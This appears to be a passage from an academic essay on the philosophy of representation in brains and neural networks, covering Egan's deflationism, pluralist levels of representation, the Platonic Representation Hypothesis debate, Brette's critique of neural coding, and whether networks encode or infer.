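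Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, denies that we have to choose between the two pictures and doubts that we can always separate them. When we say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it was raining, we both give a cause of her behaviour and show that it was reasonable. This answers the charge that Egan would give up the everyday picture, but it does not answer Chirimuuta's point about evidence. The fact that a computational theory can do without content does not show that a person's belief has content only relative to a gloss.

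The people who provide the glosses raise another difficulty. A theorist has a purpose in describing the frog's state as *fly*, and that purpose is about something. If the purpose also has content only relative to a gloss, someone must provide that gloss, for some further purpose. Egan can say that causal processes in the theorist's brain explain why the theorist provides the gloss. But that does not give definite content to the purpose, which was supposed to settle the content of the frog's state. The difficulty does not arise for a classifier if we take for granted that its users have purposes.

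### Whether a gloss explains success and error

When the classifier puts a photograph of a horse in the "horse" folder, we can explain its success without a gloss. The photograph produced activations that scored 2.2 along the horse direction, the later layers turned this into a high score for "horse", and in the photographs the network receives, patterns with this effect nearly always come from horses. We can explain in the same way why the cow at night scored 1.8 and went into the same folder, leaving out only that this result was a mistake.

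Suppose a road authority installs the same network to warn drivers of large animals, and connects the "horse" score to a warning light. The person who sorts photographs counts the cows at night as errors, but the road authority counts them as successes. It complains about the cows in daylight, which score only 0.2 and set off no warning. Every weight and activation is the same in the two cases. A gloss therefore determines which outputs count as successes, and so what we ask about them, but it doesn't explain why the network gave a particular output.

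One commenter on Egan's precis argued that purposes affect the whole theory, because we can't pick out the correlations that matter until we know what a system is for. Egan replied that what is being explained may be described in terms of content, even though the explanation is not. With the classifier, we don't need content even to describe what is being explained. We can define success, without semantic words, as a photograph taken of a horse ending up in a certain folder.

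Shea would say that training, not the user, sets the standard, so the state still represents horses even though the road authority has found a new use for it. Egan sees no reason to privilege training history over all the direction's other relations to the world. Someone who wants to explain why training produced the direction has good reason to call it a representation of horses, but *horsey outline* might be a better description for predicting what will activate it. Likewise, whether a coffee feature that activates on coffins is mistaken or just mislabelled depends on what one wants to use it for.

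Orlandi thinks this gives too much weight to our purposes. We can't say exactly what a toad's cells represent, but that does not show that they represent nothing, or that we decide what they represent. The way the mechanism works, together with the system and surroundings it works in, rules out most candidates. Egan agrees that most are ruled out, as her example of share prices shows, so the two differ over what to say about the few that remain. A realist can say that the cells have a somewhat indefinite content, just as a hill has no exact boundary. This is reasonable, but it would not tell us whether the response to the cow was an error, because the remaining candidates include both *horse* and *horse or cow at night*.

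Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question in claiming that content is not essential. Egan argues that the filter would be the same mechanism in an auditory system, where its states would have other contents. But an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge, and someone who sorts instruments by what they measure will count these as different. Sorting by mathematical function is useful, but that doesn't show that sorting by what is measured is wrong.

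Matthen argues that content explains behaviour as well as classifying it. A sphere and a lighting effect can produce the same visual state. In either case, people cup their hands to pick up what they see, and expect it to roll if it is on a slope. They have learned that spheres roll, not that things that look like spheres roll, and they can tell the two apart by touch. Matthen concludes that they expect what they see to roll because they take it to be a sphere. If this response to the visual state is innate, the content *sphere* comes from the visual system and not from a commentator.

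Egan's reply, *Explaining Representation*, restates that objective facts help fix cognitive content, along with the task and practical considerations. A deflationist could add that sight and touch both feed a later state that leads people to expect something to roll, which is another causal fact. Still, Matthen has identified something the classifier lacks. It has no second way of checking whether the animal was a cow, and it uses the answer only to choose a folder, so little in its behaviour distinguishes mistaking the cow for a horse from responding to a horse-like outline. Far fewer glosses would fit a system with more senses and more uses for the answer.

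Another reason Egan gives for keeping content out of the theory proper is that theorists want their theories to hold where a particular gloss does not apply. This also applies to networks that people move between settings. If someone connects the classifier to an infrared camera, the claim that the direction represents horses could lead us to expect that it will keep detecting them. But from the weights and the facts about how animals look in infrared, we might work out that it will respond to anything warm with four legs.

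## The pluralist view: several notions of representation for several aims

Egan gives one account of what researchers do when they write that a state represents horses. Pluralists think researchers do several things with the same words, each legitimate for some purpose. An engineer may mean only that one can tell from the state whether there was a horse. A neuroscientist may mean that an animal relies on the state to find its way. If pluralists are right, we can't say whether a state really is a representation until we know which notion the speaker means.

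Ben Baker, Richard Lange, Andrew Richmond and their colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, develop this view in *Use and usability*. They doubt that any single concept of representation would satisfy everyone, even within their own group, so they sort the existing notions by how much each requires.

### Four aspects and three levels

They distinguish four aspects of a state, illustrated here by a rat looking for food in a maze. A state in the rat's brain *carries information* about something if the two are statistically dependent. The information is *useful* if it bears on the rat's goals, so the position of the food is useful, while the texture of the walls usually isn't unless the rat might climb out. The state has a *usable format* if later stages could extract the information. The retina's output, for example, contains enough information to identify an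 object, but not in a usable format, because extracting it takes a lot of further processing. The rat *actually uses* the state if the state affects later processing or behaviour.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Every layer of a network therefore represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This notion lets computer scientists ask whether a layer keeps everything a task requires and discards the rest, without first settling what representation is. But it gives a state far too many contents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, so at Level 1 they represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a piece of texture, all at once.

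Level 1 doesn't allow for error either. Someone wearing prism glasses that swap left and right will at first reach left for things on the right. We would like to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, but their visual states carry as much information about location as anyone else's, since each position still produces a distinct state.

Level 2 requires information that is relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use. The typical experiment trains a linear probe, assuming that later layers or brain areas can do roughly what the probe does. This lets researchers ask how a system *might* perform a task. Level 2 also explains why a brain or a network needs many stages of processing. Later stages can't add information about an object to what the retina supplied, but they can make that information easier to read. Level 2 also covers cells that become active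 for a maze route that a mouse has never taken, because their activity can be useful for planning.

Error becomes possible at Level 2. Suppose an area of the brain responds to electrical outlets exactly as it does to faces. At Level 1 it represents *face or outlet*, and is never wrong. If its task is to recognise people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. This deals with the disjunction problem, but only because the researcher supplied the task. Someone who assigned a different task, as the road authority did, would find different mistakes. A state can also meet Level 2 even if the system never uses it.

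At level 3, the system must use the information it carries. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its brain carry information about the directions of single dots or clusters, but only some of these affect the judgement. When researchers stimulated neurons in one visual area that respond most strongly to a particular direction, the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. Experiments like this show how a system actually performs a task. They also help trace particular errors, such as a robot hand closing on thin air because some inner state had the effect that a solid object would normally have. At this level, we can also describe the person with the prism glasses as misusing intact information.

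Level 3 has its own drawbacks. Intervening precisely on a brain is difficult, and knowing that a state matters doesn't tell us its content, as the long dispute about the frog shows. Level 3 also leaves out states that will matter only later. A traveller who has memorised a foreign phrase as mere sound can't yet do anything with it, but the memory may help when they start to learn the language. A stricter notion thus lets us answer some questions but makes others harder to ask, so the group does not rank the levels.

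The group defines a user as whatever process takes up the state in performing a task, whether that is a later layer, the whole animal or someone outside it. A baby's inner state may represent discomfort to the baby, and a need for help within the larger system of baby and parent. This definition avoids the inner reader that Ramsey warned against, but it makes Level 3 much easier to satisfy than Ramsey's test. The rod on his first driverless car carries information about the wall, which is relevant to staying on the track, and the car uses it to steer. So the rod qualifies at all three levels, although Ramsey would call it a mere relay.

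### Four relations and their formulas

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) draw more exact distinctions in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. They write *s* for the feature a researcher is interested in, *r* for the neural response and *n* for any other features. In their example, *r* may represent the ripeness of an apple (*s*), and *n* includes its colour.

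Three of their four relations use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(s) measures how uncertain we are about *s*, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r) is the amount by which learning *r* reduces that uncertainty on average. The relations are:

- **Sensitivity**, I(s;r) / H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
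- **Specificity**, I(s;r) / H(r), is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains.
- **Invariance**, 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s), is high if, once we know the feature, the other features tell us little more about the response.
- **Functionality** means that the brain uses the response as a source of information about the feature. It has no formula, because statistical dependence can't establish a cause, and the best evidence for it comes from interventions.

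The results depend on which other features the researcher includes. If all the apples in an experiment turn red as they ripen, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs some apples that stay green when ripe.

Tests can also mislead when a response depends on a combination of features. Suppose that a state is strong for photographs of horses by day and of other animals by night, and that all four kinds of photograph are equally common. On its own, the state then carries no information about whether there is a horse or about whether it is night, so its sensitivity to each is 0. But once we know that it is night, we can tell from the state with certainty whether there is a horse. A researcher who tested only one feature at a time would conclude that the state represents nothing.

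### A direction that the network doesn't use

In this invented example, a network receives 1,000 photographs, half of which show a horse. We count a direction in one of its layers as active when the direction's score passes some threshold.

| | Horse | No horse |
|---|---|---|
| Direction active | 450 | 50 |
| Direction inactive | 50 | 450 |

Before we look at the direction, a photograph is as likely to show a horse as not, so H(s) is 1 bit. If the direction is active, the probability of a horse is 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. If it is inactive, the probability is 0.1 and the remaining uncertainty is the same. The direction therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about horses. Because it is active for exactly half of the photographs, H(r) is also 1 bit, and sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.53.

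The two measures can easily differ. Suppose we define the response to include a second direction that is active for a random half of the photographs. The pair carries no more information about horses than the first direction alone, so sensitivity is still 0.53. But the pair has an entropy of 2 bits, so specificity falls to about 0.27.

We can also calculate how invariant the direction is to darkness. Suppose that 100 of the 500 photographs without a horse were taken at night, and that these include all 50 false alarms. The direction is active for 90% of the horse photographs, both by day and by night. Knowing whether a photograph was taken at night then reduces the average uncertainty about whether the direction is active, given the animal, from 0.47 to about 0.33 bits. Invariance is 0.33 / 0.47, or about 0.71.

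A researcher removes the direction from the activations, and the network's output for each photograph stays the same. At Level 1 the direction still represents horses, because it carries information about them. It also represents them at Level 2 if the network's task is to find horses, since a linear probe can read the answer with 90 per cent accuracy. At that level, the 50 false alarms are misrepresentations. At Level 3 the direction apparently represents nothing, and it causes none of the network's mistakes.

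"Apparently" is needed because the test could have missed something. The network might contain a second copy of the information that takes over when the first is removed, or later layers might respond to the direction in ways that don't affect the output for these photographs. For Baker and colleagues, use by another part of the system can count even if behaviour doesn't change, as when someone keeps in mind a fact that turns out not to matter. To rule out both possibilities, the researcher would have to examine the later layers and remove any suspected copies.

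### Three claims that go by the name of pluralism

Shea is a pluralist about what gives a state its content, since he allows several combinations of task functions and exploitable relations to do so. On his view, there is still a single answer about what each state represents. Whether the unused direction represents horses would depend on whether its correlation with them helps explain how the network does its task, and two researchers who disagreed about that couldn't both be right.

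Baker and colleagues claim that there are several *concepts* of representation. An engineer who says that the unused direction represents horses and a neuroscientist who denies it can then both be right, because they are using different concepts. They think this makes the debate over whether brains really contain representations much less important. One can still ask whether a brain has the structure that a particular concept requires.

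Pohl and colleagues accept many of the same distinctions but come close to the opposite conclusion. They believe that neuroscientists implicitly agree on what is characteristic of representation, and that individual studies supply different parts of the evidence. They cite research on cells in the parietal cortex that respond to the number of items in view. Scientists disagree about whether the items' size also affects these cells, but both sides treat this as relevant to whether the cells represent number. This is good evidence that these scientists share a standard. The argument is harder to extend to machine learning, where many people call any layer a representation and don't regard this as a claim that still needs testing.

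None of these authors quite makes the further claim that each use is a hybrid of ordinary aboutness and technical conditions. *Use and usability* comes nearest, because it starts from inner states that have content or meaning, or stand in for something, and then adds the conditions of each level. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, by Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren, also finds some overlap between engineering and philosophy, in that both involve one thing standing for, encoding or carrying information about another.

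The hybrid claim fits some levels better than others. Level 1 keeps only the sense in which smoke means fire, so it probably keeps nothing distinctive of ordinary aboutness. Level 2 adds the possibility of being wrong relative to a task, and Level 3 adds that the system depends on the state. At these two levels, "represents" does seem to combine part of the everyday notion with a technical test. Even so, Baker and colleagues think a system could have representations at every level and still lack beliefs or understanding.

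### Richmond's change of question

In a single-authored paper, *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues more radically that philosophers of neuroscience should stop asking what representation is and ask what the notion does for scientists. Philosophers usually want to know how explanations that mention representations work. They assume that these explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, so they try to define that property. Cummins's talk of an explanatory loan rests on this assumption. Richmond rejects it and suggests that thinking in terms of representation helps scientists build and understand causal models.

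Richmond's best example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears calculated the movements of the sun and moon. To work out what its parts did, researchers in effect used the sky as a model of the gears. They made sense of one part, a pin that moves in a slot, by matching it to an irregularity in the moon's motion.

Neuroscientists do much the same with brains. Suppose a mouse runs 3 metres east and 4 metres north, then takes the direct route home. By geometry, that route is 5 metres long. If the mouse reliably gets home this way, the relation between the outward path and the direct route is a rough model of what its brain does. The steps for calculating the route suggest more detailed models of the brain processes that link the two. When researchers describe brain states as representing distances and directions, they specify which parts of the geometry to compare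 with which parts of the brain. Richmond sums this up by saying that the environment models the brain, not the other way round.

Richmond doesn't offer this as a definition of representation, and it would fail as one. One mouse's navigation system is an excellent model of another's, but neither represents the other. Richmond thinks science can do without a definition. An ecologist can explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees, although biologists have no agreed definition of a fish or a tree. Richmond calls this approach methodological nominalism. It sets aside the property of being a representation without denying that the property exists, and it accepts that the brain states and their causal roles are real.

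On this account, calling something a misrepresentation is a way of simplifying a model. A mineralogist calls a crystal imperfect when it departs from the ideal form, and may then ignore the departure. Similarly, someone modelling how people recognise faces can ignore times when a tired subject mistakes a lamp for a face. The modeller can include types of error that are informative, such as the tendency to see faces in electrical outlets.

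Evidence can guide the choice of model. Some activity in rats' brains seemed to reflect both where they were and which way they intended to turn. But rats move to one side of the track when they are about to turn, so their actual location explains the activity. This is a reason to say that the cells represent location.

Richmond's view resembles Egan's but gives representational thinking a larger role in research. On Richmond's view, it helps scientists find the causal theory, as well as connect the finished theory with what people wanted to know. Richmond also claims that the complaint that deflationary views collapse into realism or eliminativism does not apply, because it is about accounts of what representation is, and Richmond does not offer one.

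The proposal is persuasive as a description of how neuroscientists work, and it suggests experiments. Psychologists have studied what people predict from explanations in terms of purposes or mechanisms, and could do the same for explanations in terms of representations. The proposal is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the classifier was wrong about the cow, because to the classifier's owner a mistake is more than a departure that the modeller may leave out. Richmond's change of question also doesn't answer the philosopher who asks how thoughts can be about anything, since that question is not only about how neuroscience works.

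### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The main objection to pluralism is that it makes a common mistake easier, in which a researcher shows that a network represents something in a weak sense and someone then draws a conclusion that needs a stronger one. Landau and Keren think this has happened with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network has learned only from images and another only from text.

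Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Suppose one image shows a horse. We find the ten other images whose activations in a vision network are most like those of the horse image, and the ten other captions whose activations in a language model are most like those of the horse's caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those images, the horse image scores 0.3. The average score over all the images measures how closely similarity in one network matches similarity in the other. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match vision networks more closely.

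Landau and Keren do not object to calling this a result about "representations" in the loose machine-learning sense, but they do object to using the agreement to show that networks are recovering the structure of reality. If two networks both placed cows at night among the horses, their score would be the same whether both were mistaken about the cows or both correctly represented *horse or cow at night*. Landau and Keren acknowledge a more modest reading, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. But Huh and colleagues also linked their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories progressively reveal how the world is.

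Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the agreement was also spurious. Some similarity measures give positive scores even to unrelated networks, and the scores grow with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

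To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and found the best match again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold, t, that scores from chance alone would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. A score s at or above t is then adjusted to (s − t) / (1 − t), and a score below t is set to 0. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.125.

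Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For agreement about nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The group therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

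Landau and Keren take this as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, but they seem to confuse two problems. Shuffling removes chance agreement, but cows at night resemble horses systematically, and two networks that group such cows with horses will still agree after the correction. Gröger and colleagues showed that some of the evidence for convergence was weaker than it looked, but even perfect evidence of convergence would not settle what the networks represent.

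The way other researchers cite the hypothesis better supports the charge of sliding. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, observe that people usually invoke its broad, appealing form and rarely mention that it was tested on a small set of images, each paired with one caption. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more items to choose from, a vision network might match a photograph of a car to cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to cars of the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange things differently within them.

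Ramidi and Scharp (2026), who criticize the hypothesis in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks share a structure but deny that it must be a fundamental level of reality. It might instead come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originated. Yet even they begin by conflating "represent the world in the same way" with "share an underlying geometry". Landau and Keren argue that sharing a geometry doesn't establish that networks represent the world in the same way.

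### What a pluralist can reply

A pluralist can agree that the slide is a mistake and propose distinguishing the senses more carefully to avoid it. Baker and colleagues urge computer scientists to state which level they mean. They place comparisons of similarity patterns at Level 2, because these show that two systems hold similar information in a similar format, but not that either system uses it. A Level 3 comparison would feed one network's activations into the later layers of another and test whether the second network still performed well. Landau and Keren similarly want researchers to identify the states that carry content and show how those states contribute to success and failure at particular tasks.

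*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much stating the criterion can help. Suppose three animals are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the horse in one network, and at 1, 4 and 9 in another. The nearest animal and the order of the rest are the same in both networks, but the distances differ. The paper ranks such criteria by strength. The Platonic hypothesis implies agreement on all the distances, the strongest criterion, but the evidence for it concerns shared neighbours, one of the weakest.

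This ordering explains much of the conflict between the studies. A search for ten neighbours among millions of items compares networks at a much finer scale than a search among 1,024, so at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found reflects the change of scale. The correction that Gröger and colleagues used can also create or remove a trend. For one family of language models, it turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). But when Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, halfway through the language models or at the end, the direction of the trend stayed the same after the correction. They conclude that it is still an open question whether networks converge on the overall pattern of distances.

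*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposed that networks converge, both locally and globally, on relations among things rather than on distances. Its global evidence came from minimum spanning trees, which link all the items with the shortest possible total length. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeated the local one.

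The pluralist's advice succeeds here, because researchers who seemed to contradict one another were often applying different tests. But these tests all compare networks with each other, not with the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what "Platonic object" the networks are supposed to be converging on. Stating which test was used shows that the claim about reality needs separate evidence, but it doesn't provide that evidence.

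The advice also works only if later authors keep the qualification when they cite a result. A careful author may write that the unused direction represents horses at Level 2. If the next author drops "at Level 2", readers will wrongly expect the network to rely on the direction when it sorts photographs. It would be safer to report that a linear probe can detect horses from this layer with 90 per cent accuracy, and that removing the direction didn't change the output.

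## Whether "encodes" and "infers" keep their ordinary meaning

Researchers who are wary of "represents" often write that a network encodes the animal in a photograph, or infers it. Engineers and statisticians have exact definitions for both verbs, which can make them seem safer. But people also encode messages for each other and infer things from what they know, and it is easy to slip from the technical meaning to the everyday one.

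### What it takes to encode something

In the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, a code is a rule that assigns a signal to each message a source might produce. Suppose half of the photographs a network receives show a horse, a quarter a cow, an eighth a car and an eighth a person. An efficient code gives the more common messages shorter signals, such as 0 for a horse, 10 for a cow, 110 for a car and 111 for a person. The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 binary digits, and no code that allows error-free decoding has a shorter average. This calculation uses only the probabilities, so the result would be the same for four tunes with the same probabilities. Shannon said that the meaning of messages was irrelevant to the engineering problem. In a loose version of this sense, an activation encodes the presence of a horse if the two are statistically dependent.

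"Encodes" can also mean that a scientist can decode the activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that this may show very little. A decoder could learn to tell from someone's neural activity whether they are looking at one particular photograph of a cat or one of a dog. This would work even with signals from the retina, since any two different pictures affect the retina differently. To show that a brain area separates cats from dogs, researchers have to test the decoder on animals that weren't in its training data. Even then, the area might respond only to the shape of the ears.

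The decoder's weights can mislead too. If one spot in the brain carries a signal mixed with noise, and its neighbour carries only the same noise, the decoder does best by subtracting the neighbour's activity. It then relies heavily on a spot that, taken alone, carries no information about the animal.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve "represents" for activity that has the function of conveying information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. "Encodes" in this sense keeps more of its everyday meaning because the signal has a receiver. But unlike a person reading a telegram, the receiver has no codebook and can use the signal without understanding what it stands for.

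### Brette's case against the neural code

Brette (2018) argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that neuroscientists confuse these senses. Suppose an experimenter shows an animal bars at various angles and finds that a cell's firing rate varies with the angle. "The cell encodes the angle" is then a harmless way to report a correlation. But if the firing rate also varies with the bar's brightness, the experimenter can work out the angle from it only by knowing the brightness. The experimenter would be wrong to add that later brain areas "read" or "decode" the angle, because that assumes those areas also have information about the brightness.

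Brette gave another example in *Neural coding* (2019), a reply to commentators. Many sensory neurons fire less when a stimulus stays the same. A cell might fire 20 times a second when a dim light first appears, and at the same rate for a much brighter light once the cell has adapted. Researchers may describe such adaptation as a way of transmitting more information, but this is true only for a receiver that takes the adaptation into account. The experimenter can do this, but showing that the animal's brain does requires further evidence.

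A case from research on hearing shows how the confusion can mislead scientists. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds mostly by comparing their loudness at the two ears. Researchers found brainstem cells whose firing rate varied with the difference in loudness, and for decades they thought these cells encoded it for the rest of the brain. Brette reports that they had been recording the wrong cells. The cells that send signals to other areas fire only briefly, and researchers had missed them. An observer could decode the difference from the recorded cells, but other areas were not receiving signals from those cells.

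Several commentators think using the metaphor more carefully would be enough. De Wit and colleagues agree that researchers often concentrate on what they themselves can decode, and propose asking what the brain might be able to decode. Brette answers that a decoder turns signals back into the original message, whereas a brain turns activity into more activity and eventually into movement. Kriegeskorte and Douglas say much the same about the direction of processing, but conclude only that a model of the brain's own decoding should lead to movements rather than back to the stimulus. The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "decode".

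Suppose an animal is flying to food due east, at 90°, and the sun is at 150°. To stay on course, the animal must keep the sun 60° to its right. Gallistel defended the stronger claim that its brain must therefore subtract one angle from the other, and so must encode both. Brette objects that the evidence comes entirely from behaviour, so it shows that the animal flies *as if* it had subtracted the angles, but not that any neurons encode them.

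Garson replied that the code metaphor had been necessary for discovery. Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist Edgar Adrian showed that neurons fire faster when a stimulus is stronger, and Garson found it hard to see how Adrian could have framed his questions without the metaphor. This claim seems too strong because, as Brette points out, scientists study how rain depends on atmospheric pressure without supposing that either encodes the other.

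Brette's deeper complaint is that the metaphor treats the brain as a bureaucracy, in which each official reads a form, fills in another and passes it on. But brain areas influence each other continuously, and the timing matters. Barack and Jaegle answered that one can build a circular system from simple relations between pairs of parts. Brette compares this to studying gears in pairs, since any two of three gears may turn together, but none can move if all three touch each other.

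The classifier, however, does work rather like a bureaucracy. Its layers work in a fixed order, and the exact timing makes no difference. Training has also adjusted the later layers to suit the signals from earlier ones. The claim that a layer encodes something for later layers may therefore be easier to defend for some artificial networks than for brains. But Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, argued that thinking in terms of codes is not a sufficient guide to building a system that learns to pursue goals in a complex, changing environment.

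### Wu's distinction between encoding and content

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, separates natural information, such as tree rings carry about a tree's age, from two things that a learning system might have. One is a statistical encoding, a state that compresses regularities in data. Wu counts the weights and activations of neural networks as examples. The other is a "content-manipulable representation", which has to meet three conditions:

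- The state stands for something, and what it stands for makes it the state it is.
- The system's later operations are sensitive to what the state is about, not just to its position in a statistical space.
- The state can be wrong, and its being wrong counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in the eyes of an observer.

The classifier's horse direction is part of a statistical encoding, but it probably doesn't meet the last condition. When the cow at night activates the direction strongly, nothing in the trained network registers a failure. Labels corrected the network during training, but people supplied them. An animal that approaches a supposed horse, smells a cow and revises its expectations comes closer to what Wu has in mind.

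It is harder to see how to test the second condition. Fodor held that a computer's operations respond only to the form of its symbols. A network's operations, similarly, respond only to numbers. If that rules out sensitivity to content in networks, it also rules it out for Fodor's mental symbols. But if a system can be sensitive to content because it has a suitable form, then a position in a statistical space might be such a form. Wu reasonably says that the contrast is not one of complexity, but this leaves researchers without a measurement to distinguish the two. Wu doesn't insist that weaker states shouldn't be called "representations".

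### From running a model to drawing a conclusion

Machine-learning engineers call running a trained network "inference", to distinguish it from training. In this sense the classifier infers whenever it turns an image into scores, even if the image is random noise and the scores are useless. Used this way, the word doesn't describe how the network reached its answer.

Statistical inference means drawing a conclusion about something unknown from data, given assumptions about how the data arose. The conclusion can be judged by how well it fits the data and assumptions, whether a statistician works it out on paper or a computer does the arithmetic.

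In the 1860s, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception involves unconscious inference. If someone presses gently on the outer corner of a closed eye, a patch of light seems to appear on the side nearest the nose. The pressure stimulates a part of the retina that light normally reaches from that side. Helmholtz thought the mind locates the light as if by reasoning from past experience. Yet the light seems to stay in the same place even when the person knows that there is only a finger, whereas people normally give up a conclusion reached by ordinary reasoning once they know it is false.

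Philosophers often mean something more demanding by "infers". Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. He holds that a thinker infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, calls this requirement by its usual name, the Taking Condition.

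The condition is meant to exclude mere association. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, imagines a depressive who, on thinking "I am having so much fun", always goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The contents of the two thoughts explain why one follows the other, but the person doesn't believe the second on the basis of the first. In a real inference, the premises become the person's reason for believing the conclusion, so we can assess that reason as good or bad and hold the person responsible for how well they reason.

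By these standards, neither a visual system nor a computer infers anything, because people can't control what their visual systems do and we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. But Boghossian says he is stipulating the notion that interests him, the one that matters for judging how rationally people manage their beliefs. He allows that a weaker notion, of transitions that are sensitive to content, may be what others mean by inference in animals, visual systems and machines. So he need not disagree with a vision scientist who says that the visual system infers.

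Even for people, the Taking Condition is controversial. If it took an inference to see that premises support a conclusion, that inference would need another act of taking, and so on forever. Boghossian answers that in basic cases we simply have an intuition that the conclusion follows. Acting on the intuition takes no further inference either, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left needs no further reasoning when it does. Wright (2012) thinks we should drop the condition. Smithies argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we have gained by inference.

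In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give an account of inference that a scientist could apply below the level of the whole person. They hold that inference is, at its core, a transition between language-like mental representations, guided by a rule built into the architecture of the mind. The classifier would probably fail this test too, though because its states aren't obviously language-like rather than because nobody would blame it.

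### Combining sight and touch

A simple case of perception helps show what might separate an inference from a mere output. A block looks 10 cm wide but feels 12 cm wide. Repeated measurements have a variance of 1 cm² by sight and 4 cm² by touch. If neither sense is biased and their errors are independent, we can give sight the weight *w* and touch the weight 1 − *w*. The combined estimate is then 10*w* + 12(1 − *w*), and its variance is *w*² + 4(1 − *w*)².

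This variance is smallest when *w* is 0.8. The best estimate is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 cm, with a variance of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which is lower than with sight alone. A plain average of 11 cm would have a variance of 1.25, so ignoring touch would be better than giving it equal weight. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) applies models of human perception to networks that take both images and text, and notes that people often combine their senses in nearly this way.

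Suppose a network receives the same two measurements and outputs 10.4. It might have stored the formula 0.8 × sight + 0.2 × touch. We can test this by putting the block in fog, so that the variance of sight rises to 4 as well. If the measurements stay the same, the best estimate is now 11, but the stored formula still gives 10.4. A network that takes account of the evidence should also use what it has learned about such blocks. If they are usually about 8 cm wide, with a variance of 4, the best estimate in clear air falls from 10.4 to 10.

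Passing such tests isn't quite enough either. Suppose one spring pulls a bead on a ruler towards the 10 cm mark and another, a quarter as stiff, pulls it towards the 12 cm mark. The bead comes to rest at 10.4 cm. If somebody loosens the stiffer spring to match the other when fog makes sight less reliable, the bead moves to 11 cm. Hardly anyone would say the springs infer the width of the block, because a person has to judge how reliable sight is and adjust them.

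So we should ask whether something inside the network varies with the reliability of each measurement and controls how much weight that measurement gets. Researchers could look for a state that changes when the view gets foggy, then alter that state while leaving the measurements unchanged. If the output moves from 10.4 to 11, the network is doing more than reproducing the right answer. Reliability need not have its own state, since a blurred picture might produce weaker activations, which then get less weight. Such a network can still count as carrying out statistical inference, as long as the strength of its activations varies with reliability in the right way over many cases.

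The evidence on current models so far concerns their answers. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from two slightly conflicting cues, one of them an image. All six gave the image more weight when an ideal observer would have, but they usually gave it too little. Their average weights for the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, against ideal weights of 0.15 to 0.54. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) reports that GPT-5 Mini answered perfectly from text but failed to integrate visual cues efficiently. A model's accuracy with one kind of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how it combines several.

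These results support the "as if" claim that models weigh evidence roughly as a statistician would, though with biases. Brette, following the commentator Rahnev, warns against moving from "people behave as if they calculated with probabilities" to "the brain encodes the probabilities". Making the same move for a network also requires separate evidence, such as the experiment with the altered state.

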